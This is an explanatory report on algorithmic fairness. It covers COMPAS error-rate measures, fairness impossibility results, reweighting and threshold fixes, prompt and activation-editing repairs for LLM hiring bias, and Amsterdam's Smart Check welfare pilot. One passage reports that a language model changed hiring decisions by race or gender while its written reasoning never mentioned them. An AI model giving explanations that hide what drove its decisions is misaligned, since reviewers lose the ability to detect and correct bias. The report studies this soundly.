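DoNews recounts a case from the Science paper in which a patient had weak legs, repeated falls, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 on its own pursued nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with the patient's earlier stomach surgery and lack of fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy. This is a single example, and any of the panel's roles might have made the connection. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, judges that the arrangement of roles improves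 accuracy but that the underlying models account for most of it.

To measure what one component contributes, researchers have to run the system with and without it. Marozzo and Liò (2026) did this in *LLM-as-an-Investigator* for their own system, which diagnoses faults in machinery, plumbing and electrical equipment. One component proposes an observation that would count against the leading explanation and asks the user about it. On 100 problems taken from technical forums, the full system scored 79.2 out of 100 for diagnostic quality. It scored 74.0 without this component and 72.8 without the one that keeps a structured list of competing explanations.

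A gain of about five points is useful, but the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 100 cases. If Dr. Challenger helps MAI-DxO by a similar amount, that explains only a small part of its 47-point lead over the physicians. Even with the critique, a user's suggestion could mislead Marozzo and Liò's system. When they added a plausible but wrong guess from the user to ten problems, the system chose the wrong cause in two.

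### Can a person's group act as the first guess?

An assistant that sees an Eastside address might start by guessing that the applicant is a bad risk, ask about debts but not about savings, and stop once it finds a problem. None of these studies tested for this directly. The puzzles used numbers, nonsense words and invented authors, and the triage experiment did not vary the patient's background. Huang and colleagues included questions that invite a stereotyped answer, but the models did not choose what to ask.

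The closest evidence comes from Mahmud Omar and colleagues, who changed only the description of the patient in emergency cases and found that the models changed how often they recommended scans and mental health assessments. A cue to group membership can therefore affect what evidence a model recommends collecting. But these results don't show whether the model had an initial guess about the patient, or whether a normal test result would have changed its diagnosis.

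Questioning some groups more than others can do harm even if the model reads every answer fairly. Suppose 20% of applicants from both Eastside and Westside have a missed payment that only their bank statements reveal. If the assistant requests statements from 60% of Eastside applicants and 20% of Westside applicants, it will find missed payments for 12% of Eastside applicants and 4% of Westside applicants. Every entry in the lender's files is accurate, but the recorded rate of missed payments is three times as high for Eastside. A model trained on these files would learn that difference, just as the policing software learned from records of where police had patrolled.

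The paired hiring audits could not have detected this problem, because they gave the model the whole file. A direct test would give an assistant applicants who differ only in a cue such as the name, and release the rest of each file only on request. Researchers could then record which documents the assistant requested and opened, and what it decided. They would also need to vary whether the hidden documents supported or contradicted the stereotype. If the assistant requested favourable documents less often for one group than for the other, or if those documents changed its decision less often for that group, it would be using the cue as a first guess that it failed to test.

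## Can a system be fair by every reasonable measure at once?

Paired audits don't show how often a system is wrong about real people from each group, or whether its scores are equally reliable for both groups. Other measures do, but they often conflict.

### The measures on one small table

Suppose a tool rates defendants as high or low risk. To test it, a court releases 1,000 people from each of two groups, whatever their rating, and follows them for two years. A person counts as having reoffended if the police arrest them again during that time.

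| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffended | 300 | 180 |
| High risk, did not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 200 | 120 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 300 | 580 |

Most of the common measures are percentages of these counts.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of everyone rated high risk | 50% | 30% |
| False positive rate: share rated high risk among people who did not reoffend | 40% | 17% |
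| False negative rate: share rated low risk among people who reoffended | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value: share who reoffended among people rated high risk | 60% | 60% |
| Share who reoffended among people rated low risk | 40% | 17% |

People rated high-risk reoffended at the same rate in both groups, so the tool satisfies predictive parity. Calibration is stricter and requires the groups' reoffending rates to match at every score. The tool isn't calibrated, because people rated low-risk reoffended more than twice as often in group A as in group B.

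The table doesn't show whether the tool treats matched individuals equally. The tool might give the same rating to any two defendants with the same file and still produce all these gaps, because the two groups have different files. Someone also has to decide who counts as a match. Darnell, who earns less because employers rejected him for his name, could be matched with a white man who has the same income or with one who has the same ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars think that such disadvantages are part of what race is, so that no clean match exists.

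### The dispute over COMPAS

The conflict between these measures became famous in 2016, when the news organization ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 without using race, and ProPublica counted scores of 5 or more as higher risk. The table gives the results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
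|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups, as *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) recounts. Both findings were correct, and both appear in ProPublica's own tables.

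A large gap in error rates remained when Chouldechova raised the cut-off to 7, though some critics had thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low. Differences in criminal history don't fully explain the gap either. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

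*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly included too many people who had reoffended in its two-year dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the base rates and the positive predictive values, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

### Why the measures conflict

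Chouldechova showed that four of these quantities are tied together:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the group's base rate, the share who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value.

The formula is a way of counting false alarms. The tool correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. If PPV is 60%, every three correct flags come with two false ones, which is the ratio (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing the false flags by the share of people who do not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate. In the small table, PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups, but the base rates are 50% and 30%:

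Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40

Group B: 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.17

If a tool has the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for two groups, any gap in their false positive rates comes from their different base rates alone, so the gap can arise even if the tool is not prejudiced.

The court can equalize the false positive rates only by giving up something else. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept its positive predictive value equal for both groups and lowered the Black false positive rate to match the white one, it would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. In the small table, the court could equalize both error rates by wrongly rating another 160 people from group B as high risk. A high-risk rating in group B would then be right only 39% of the time, and nobody in group A would be better off.

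Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that estimate a probability. They set three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who don't reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

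The proof is short. In a calibrated system, the scores in a group add up to the number of people who reoffend, which is 500 in group A and 300 in group B. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of people who do. If these averages are the same in both groups, then

Group A: 500*x* + 500*y* = 500

Group B: 700*x* + 300*y* = 300

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and the system could satisfy them by giving everyone the same score, though that would not help a judge tell defendants apart.

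Calibration also rules out equal average scores when base rates differ, because each group's average has to match its base rate. None of this depends on how the system arrives at its scores, so a judge who estimated the risks without software would face the same conflict.

### How close to equal a system can get

The theorem rules out exact equality, which few people would insist on. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed differences of up to five percentage points. They found many combinations of error rates and positive predictive values that qualify, provided the base rates differ by less than 20 points.

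They then looked for such combinations in five real datasets. In American employment data, with base rates of 44% for women and 49% for men, a selection that met all three constraints existed no matter how many people they had to select. For a Ukrainian school exam in German, with base rates of 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, none existed. But Bell and colleagues searched with the outcomes already known, so they showed that a nearly fair selection can exist, not that a model could find it in advance.

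According to Chouldechova's formula, even COMPAS could have had gaps of no more than five points between Black and white defendants on all three measures. For example, Black defendants could have had a false positive rate of 28% and a positive predictive value of 64%. But the tool would then have missed 52% of the Black defendants who reoffended (the false negative rate), compared with 28% in ProPublica's data.

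Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculated how much unfairness a system has to distribute among the measures. They considered scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. For these, a weighted sum of the calibration gap and the two gaps in average scores equals

mean squared error × (group's share of those who reoffend − its share of those who don't)

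In the small table, group A makes up 62.5% of the people who reoffended and 41.7% of those who didn't, so the second factor is 0.208. Halving the tool's squared error would halve the total unfairness, while a correction that makes the tool less accurate would increase it. However, gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, so a small total doesn't guarantee that each gap is small.

Training a model longer on the same records may not narrow the gap in errors. In *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt showed that ordinary training often produces calibration within groups, so a vendor who reports calibration may only be describing a result of ordinary training. The paper also proves that the closer a model comes to the best possible score, the more strongly it violates the measures based on equal errors and equal selection. To reduce total errors,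 the court would need better information about each defendant.

### Choosing a measure by the harm

How much each kind of error matters depends on how the court uses the score. Suppose that a high-risk rating means 12 months in jail and a low-risk rating means none. Chouldechova showed that, among people who would not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average sentences is then the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by 12 months. With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of about 2.6 months more than white defendants who would not.

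If a high-risk rating instead brought help with housing or drug treatment, a false positive would do little harm. The people with reason to complain would be those the tool missed, and COMPAS missed 48% of the white defendants who reoffended but only 28% of the Black ones. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking for scores that are calibrated and balanced for whichever class of people suffers more from errors.

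A court can also apply different measures at different stages. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who showed that under certain conditions the scores can be calibrated while the decisions based on them have equal error rates. The judge would get a score that means the same thing for everyone, and a separate rule would turn it into a decision. The decisions would still not satisfy predictive parity if the base rates differed.

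### When the labels are wrong

All these measures treat the recorded outcome as the truth, but the COMPAS data record arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

Suppose that half of each group in the small table actually reoffended, and that the police caught all the reoffenders in group A but only 60% of those in group B. The recorded base rates would be 50% and 30%, as before. If the tool rated the 200 reoffenders who escaped arrest the same way as those the police caught, 120 of them would have a high-risk rating. These would be the 120 people in group B the table counts as false positives.

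The tool would then be right about everyone in group B whom it rated high risk, but about only 60% of those in group A. Judged by the arrest records, it would appear to be right about 60% in both groups and so to satisfy predictive parity. The policing would also have produced the difference in base rates that seemed to make the conflict unavoidable.

### May an accurate average count against an individual?

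Even with accurate labels, people disagree about which measure fairness requires. The philosopher Brian Hedden uses an example about coins to argue that it requires only calibration. Suppose each person has a weighted coin with its exact chance of heads printed on it, and a system predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%. In room A, 80 people have 75% coins and 20 have 25% coins. In room B, the numbers are reversed.

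On average, 35 people in room A get tails, and the system wrongly predicts heads for 20 of them, or 57%. In room B, it makes this mistake for 5 of the 65 people who get tails, or 8%. Yet the system treats nobody unfairly, because it reads every coin correctly. The example is good evidence that unequal error rates alone don't prove unfairness.

It is less clear how much this applies to courts. A reply to Hedden, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, concludes that the other measures are still relevant to most automated systems and may be necessary for some. One important difference is that a defendant's probability isn't given in advance. His score is based on how other people with similar files behaved, so the court is judging him partly by a group average.

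Calibration also depends on which groups someone checks. In Broward County, 61.2% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of the women did, so the score was roughly calibrated by race but clearly not by sex. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects calibration as a requirement, arguing that nobody considers ordinary hiring unfair for lacking it.

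The figures for women are also a good reason to use accurate group averages. A court that ignores sex overestimates the risk from high-scoring women and may jail some of them unnecessarily. Refusing to use a true average changes who suffers from the errors but doesn't remove them. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the philosopher Benjamin Eva, who thinks it unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier.

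But if the court does take sex into account, a man can get a higher score than a woman with an identical record because of what other men did. He can't change that, however well he behaves. Relying on an accurate average can even lead to the wrong decision for most of the people it counts against. If 12% of Eastside borrowers default, a lender that refuses the whole district turns away 88 people who would have repaid for every 12 who would not.

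The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a further problem, which the philosopher David Grant calls evidentiary unfairness. Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who are good risks find that harder to prove. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson would allow generalisations about groups if the decision-maker also pays attention to how each person's own choices set them apart.

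Eidelson's condition seems right for lending, where the lender can easily obtain a borrower's payment record. It is harder to meet in a bail hearing, where the court may know little about a defendant and wrongly jailing or releasing them can do serious harm. Accuracy is a good reason to use an average there, but it doesn't resolve the complaint of someone jailed because of what other people did.

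## Can a learned stereotype be removed?

Once a court or a lender has decided which measure of fairness matters most, its developers can try to make a predictive model meet it by changing the training data, the training procedure or the cut-off, or by training many models and choosing among them. An employer that rents a language model usually has none of these options, because the company that built the model has already trained it.

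### Reweighting past cases

Reweighting makes some past cases count for more in training and others for less. The usual formula is

weight = (group's share of all cases × outcome's share of all cases) / share of cases with both

The weight is above 1 for any combination of group and outcome that is rarer than it would be if the two were unrelated. The loan officers approved 60% of group A and 40% of an equally able group B, with 1,000 applicants in each. If group had made no difference, each of the four combinations would contain 500 people.

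| | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 600 | 500 | 0.833 |
| A, refused | 400 | 500 | 1.25 |
| B, approved | 400 | 500 | 1.25 |
| B, refused | 600 | 500 | 0.833 |

In that example, deleting the group column failed because 80% of A lived in North and 80% of B in South. Reweighting works better because it balances approvals and refusals within each neighbourhood. In North, the approvals now count as 480 × 0.833 + 80 × 1.25 = 500, and the refusals also total 500. The totals are equal in South too, so neighbourhood no longer helps predict approval and the model has to rely on other features.

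That is the right result when the groups are equally able. But the formula produces the same weights when one group actually has the outcome more often. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated a medical model with accurate labels. In one set-up, 20% of the patients belonged to a minority, and 13.5% of that group had the condition, compared with 10% of everyone else. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups' false negative rates from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. About three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in the minority, whose false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. That is 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the additional missed cases.

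In the simplest of the six models tested, reweighting moves every prediction towards what it would be if the person's group had the overall rate. For this minority, it lowers the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by 0.26. A patient with a 55% chance of having the condition then gets a prediction of about 48%, below the 50% cut-off. The majority supplies most of the data, so its rate is close to the overall rate and its predictions move much less.

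When the minority had the lower rate instead, reweighting reduced its false negative rate by 11.2 points. Whether to use the method therefore depends on why the recorded rates differ. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of depression after childbirth, which doctors may miss more often in women from ethnic minorities because they screen these women less. Reweighting may correct the records if they undercount these women's cases, but if the records are right and these women have a higher rate of depression, reweighting will leave more of them untreated.

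### Constraints and separate cut-offs

Developers can also build a fairness measure into the training itself. Instead of looking only for the lowest error, training might then look for the lowest value of

error + λ × selection-rate gap

where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to narrow the gap. With λ at 0.5, a model with a 10% error rate and a 20-point gap has a total of 20. One with a 12% error rate and a 4-point gap has a total of 14, so training would settle on the second.

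The formula does not specify how to close the gap. A lender could approve more Eastside applicants who are likely to repay, approve some Eastside applicants more or less at random, or turn away good applicants from Westside. The computer scientist Hilde Weerts makes this objection in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview about a report she wrote for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. She argues that there are countless ways to select equal numbers of men and women, and that many of them do not serve the purpose of having equal numbers.

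An office can keep the same model but use a separate score cut-off for each group. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro set out this method in 2016. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 80%. It then approves 90% of the Westside applicants who would repay, but only 75% of those from Eastside. The lender might raise the Eastside figure to 90% by lowering the cut-off there to 72%. To equalize the false positive rates as well, it may have to decide some cases by lottery.

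Separate cut-offs for the two groups have drawbacks. The lender refuses a Westside applicant with a 76% chance of repaying but lends to an Eastside applicant with a 73% chance. If it breaks even at 75%, as in the earlier example, it also loses an average of 0.12 units on each loan to an applicant with a 72% chance. The lender has to know each applicant's group when it decides. To set the cut-offs correctly, it also needs to know how many of the people it refuses would have repaid, which it can't observe because of selective labels.

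### Choosing among equally accurate models

A fairer model can sometimes be just as accurate. Two models can each be wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants, but not the same 100, so the gap between groups' selection rates may be 14 points with one model and 6 with the other. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that developers can often train many equally accurate models and then choose one with less disparate impact. The choice still affects individuals, because two such models can make opposite predictions about the same person.

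A firm can always train one more model, so it needs a reason to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) develops a procedure, based on diminishing returns, for showing that a firm has searched enough. If a firm's models differ only through random choices in training, such as the order of the cases, the chance that the next one will have a smaller gap than all *n* before it is 1/(*n* + 1). After 99 models, that chance is 1%. A different training method or a new feature could still do better. The smallest gap found will also be partly due to chance in the test data, so the firm should measure that model's gap again on fresh cases.

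American lenders have the longest experience of this kind of work. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and suppliers. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. Lenders often sort features into green, yellow and red lists, with red features barred from models, and they test the riskiest models for disparate impact. But they vary widely in how they test and how hard they search for a less discriminatory model. The interviews show that routine testing is feasible, but they don't measure how much it has narrowed the gaps in lending.

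### Hiding names and adding instructions

An employer that uses a language model can at least control what information the model receives. The simplest fix is to delete names and pronouns from résumés, but other details also carry information about race and gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymized résumés saying the applicant was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. They chose colleges of similar standing in the same two cities. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. An employer could delete the college too, but where someone studied may be relevant to the job.

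The next easiest repair is to tell the model to be fair. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested this on seven models from around 2023 and 2024. The models tended to hire women more often than men with the same résumé but to offer the women less pay. Neither telling the models to evaluate everyone fairly nor asking them for reasons reliably reduced the bias, and asking for reasons also made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. The study measured bias by statistical significance, which shows how confidently a test can tell two groups apart but not how large the difference is, so it is weak evidence about how much the instructions helped.

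Earlier studies had found that instructions against bias worked well, and Karvonen and Marks tested whether this held under more realistic conditions. They used real résumés from information technology and changed the names to signal a Black or white man or woman. They wrote four instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles, and averaged the results across them. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

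The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash invited Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white ones. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, a model with downloadable weights, grew from about 2 points to 11. Gaps reached 12 points in the study as a whole, and 15 points for particular combinations of model, context and instruction. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones or women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller.

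Small changes to the prompt could remove the bias or bring it back. When the three commercial systems had to give their reasons before answering, the Meta details no longer produced a measurable gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the bias, but removing them made little difference.

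Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An employer who read the explanations would have found no sign of prejudice.

The 12-point gap is a worst case and may not be typical of newer models, since the largest racial gap in Gao and colleagues' later audit was about 3 points. Their audit didn't include careers pages or a top-10% rule, so it doesn't show whether adding these, as Karvonen and Marks did, would still have such large effects. An employer should test a model with the exact prompt it plans to use, and again whenever the prompt changes.

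### What more training can do

The company that builds a language model can also try to remove a stereotype through post-training. It could show the model pairs of résumés that differ only in the name and reward it for giving both the same answer. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training may be why OpenAI's newer models no longer favour white names.

Training may remove only the bias it covers. GPT-3.5, for example, described Black people favourably but still showed prejudice against African American English. Similarly, training a model on pairs of names might leave its response to dialect, colleges or neighbourhoods unchanged. Karvonen and Marks think targeted training might eventually remove some of the biases they found, but doubt that any external method can cover every combination of job, company and instruction.

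### Editing the directions for race and gender

So they also tried changing the model's internal processing. A language model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and transforms the list in a series of layers. Like a word embedding, each list is a point in a space with many dimensions. Models often represent a concept as a direction in this space, so the activations for text about Black applicants tend to lie further along one direction than those for text about white applicants.

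Karvonen and Marks located these lines using short invented scenarios from an earlier study. In each layer, they averaged the activations for the Black and the white versions and took the difference between the two averages. They divided this difference by the normal variation in each dimension and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction *u*. They also calculated *b*, the midpoint between the two averages along that direction. As the model read a résumé, they replaced each activation *v* with

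*v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) × *u*

Here *v* · *u* measures how far *v* lies along the direction *u*. Suppose the average is 5 for the Black versions and 3 for the white ones, so the midpoint is 4. The edit moves an activation at 5.5 to 4, and one at 2.8 also to 4, without changing either activation in any direction at right angles to *u*. The researchers did this for race and gender, at every layer and for every fragment of text.

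They tested the edit on four models with downloadable weights. It usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5, even with company details and the top-10% rule. It also reduced the gaps between colleges, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the directions. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college and were not just responding to its prestige or location.

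The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.10 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder version that set the position to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In the tests where the models had shown no bias before the edit, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

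These are the best results of any repair for language models described here, but some doubts remain. MMLU does not measure whether a model picks the better applicant. A small average gap can also hide many individual decisions that change with the name, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B in the hiring audit. Karvonen and Marks covered only two racial groups and two genders. They also cite Nguyen and Tan, who used a different method to erase racial information from two smaller models. That method roughly halved the bias but did not transfer well to new prompts.

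The edit also requires access to the model's activations. An employer can make it on a model it has downloaded, but only the provider can make it on a commercial model used over the internet. Karvonen and Marks wanted to stop race and gender from influencing a decision, not to erase every stereotype, and they accept that an edited model may still associate nurses with women.

### Two Dutch scandals

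All these results come from simulations and experiments, but the city of Amsterdam tried reweighting on a system for real welfare applicants, after two Dutch scandals had shown the risks.

In the first, the national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, reports that officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Staff who examined high-scoring claims did not know what had caused the scores. Some later told the consultancy PwC that they might have searched the documents extra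 carefully for the risk, to confirm the score.

The second concerned Rotterdam, which gave welfare recipients a fraud risk score from 2017 to 2021 and investigated those with the highest scores, according to *rotterdam risk score*. The model used people's mental health history, relationships and languages. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that it used their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers from migrant backgrounds. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

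### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, a caseworker checked each welfare application for irregularities and could pass it to investigators, who were allowed to request bank statements and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated. The city predicted savings of €2.4 million a year.

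The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as obvious proxies such as postcodes. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to individual features. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and sent every application that scored above 0.56 for further checks.

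Lighthouse Reports later audited the system. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city staff, who ran them and returned the totals. The original model's results show why the choice of measure mattered.

| Original model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
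| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harsher on Dutch applicants by the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

Equalizing the city's chosen measure would still have left innocent non-Dutch applicants more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. If the city had brought both groups to 14% on its measure, the model would have flagged about 35% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 26% of the Dutch ones. The labels were also doubtful, since the city admitted that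 deciding which applications were worth investigating was partly subjective. Past caseworkers may have been too ready to suspect foreigners, which would have inflated the 13-point difference between 60% and 47%.

### The repair and the pilot

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

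The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had needed investigating and more to those who hadn't, and did the opposite for Western applicants. When the city tested the new model, the share of people wrongly flagged was almost equal for the two groups, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the reweighting also widened the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, grew too.

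In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check screened real applications. The direction of the bias reversed.

| Who made the first selection | More often wrongly flagged, by sex | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch |
| Original model | Men | Non-Dutch |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Men | Almost equal |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women | Dutch |

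Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged in the pilot. Accounts of the system's effectiveness conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations increased, while the chance that one would uncover a problem barely changed. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method and apparently better performance, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, the city could not compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications, and neither conclusion about its effectiveness is secure.

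In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte.

### Was it chance, a change in the cases, or the wrong task?

The pilot was small, so the apparent bias against women may have been due to chance. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408. Suppose that 200 of the flags were wrong and that equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22% higher rate for women then means that about 110 women and 90 men were wrongly flagged. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in six, even if the model treated both sexes alike. With 300 wrong flags, a difference of at least 22% would occur about one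 time in eleven.

The city would have needed about 800 wrong flags to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of this size. De Koning and others wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have produced about 1,200 flags at the pilot's rate. That might have been just enough to compare men with women, but not to study smaller groups such as migrant mothers. The longer test would also have subjected hundreds of innocent people to extra checks to find out whether the system distributed those checks fairly. Re-examining applications without consequences for the applicants, as the city had done before the pilot, avoids most of this harm.

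The cases the model faced also differed from its training data. More than half of the training applications were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. If 7% is close to the true rate and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would mean only about a 9% chance that an application was worth investigating. This would explain why the model flagged too many people, and Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have raised the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain this way. Ionescu and colleagues found that reweighting could create a gap in the opposite direction in one type of model, but Amsterdam's repair had seemed to work when the city first tested it.

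Alternatively, the standard of judgement may have changed. A flag counted as wrong if staff decided the application needed no investigation. If they dismissed flags on Dutch applicants more readily than flags on foreigners, the model would appear biased against the Dutch. An independent second opinion on a random sample of applications, including some the model had not flagged, would help settle this.

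Some critics think better statistics would not have solved the main problem. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city, called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate. Its objections led the city to drop some features, including age. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who also advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off without anyone noticing. He concluded that the city had not shown enough need for the system to justify the risk.

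People who worked on Smart Check drew different lessons. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, now rules out using AI to evaluate applicants. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, points out that stopping the pilot also meant returning to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased. The consultant Jiahao Chen asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than officials. In the Cursor interview, Weerts partly agrees with Amnesty International that the Dutch government should perhaps give up such systems, but she thinks careful work could succeed in some cases, though it may not be worth it.

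Berkers is right that caseworkers deserve the same scrutiny as the model. No test can rule out bias completely, so a city that demands certainty will reject every model and keep whatever bias its staff have. A more sensible approach is to set a maximum acceptable gap between groups in advance and apply it to both the model and the staff. But Smart Check had not clearly outperformed the caseworkers, so Amsterdam had little to gain by keeping it. The evidence justified stopping this system, but it does not show that every such system must fail, because the pilot's results could have come from chance, a change in the cases, or a change in how staff judged them.

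De Zwart suggests the city could instead look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a system could also inherit stereotypes, and might overlook the people who most need help. But a person flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.

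## Do human reviewers correct a biased system?

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased. Many organisations instead have a system recommend and a person decide, and European law requires human oversight of some systems. This arrangement works only if reviewers catch more of the system's mistakes than they add. Whether they do depends partly on how people decide without a system.

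### How employers treat names without a model

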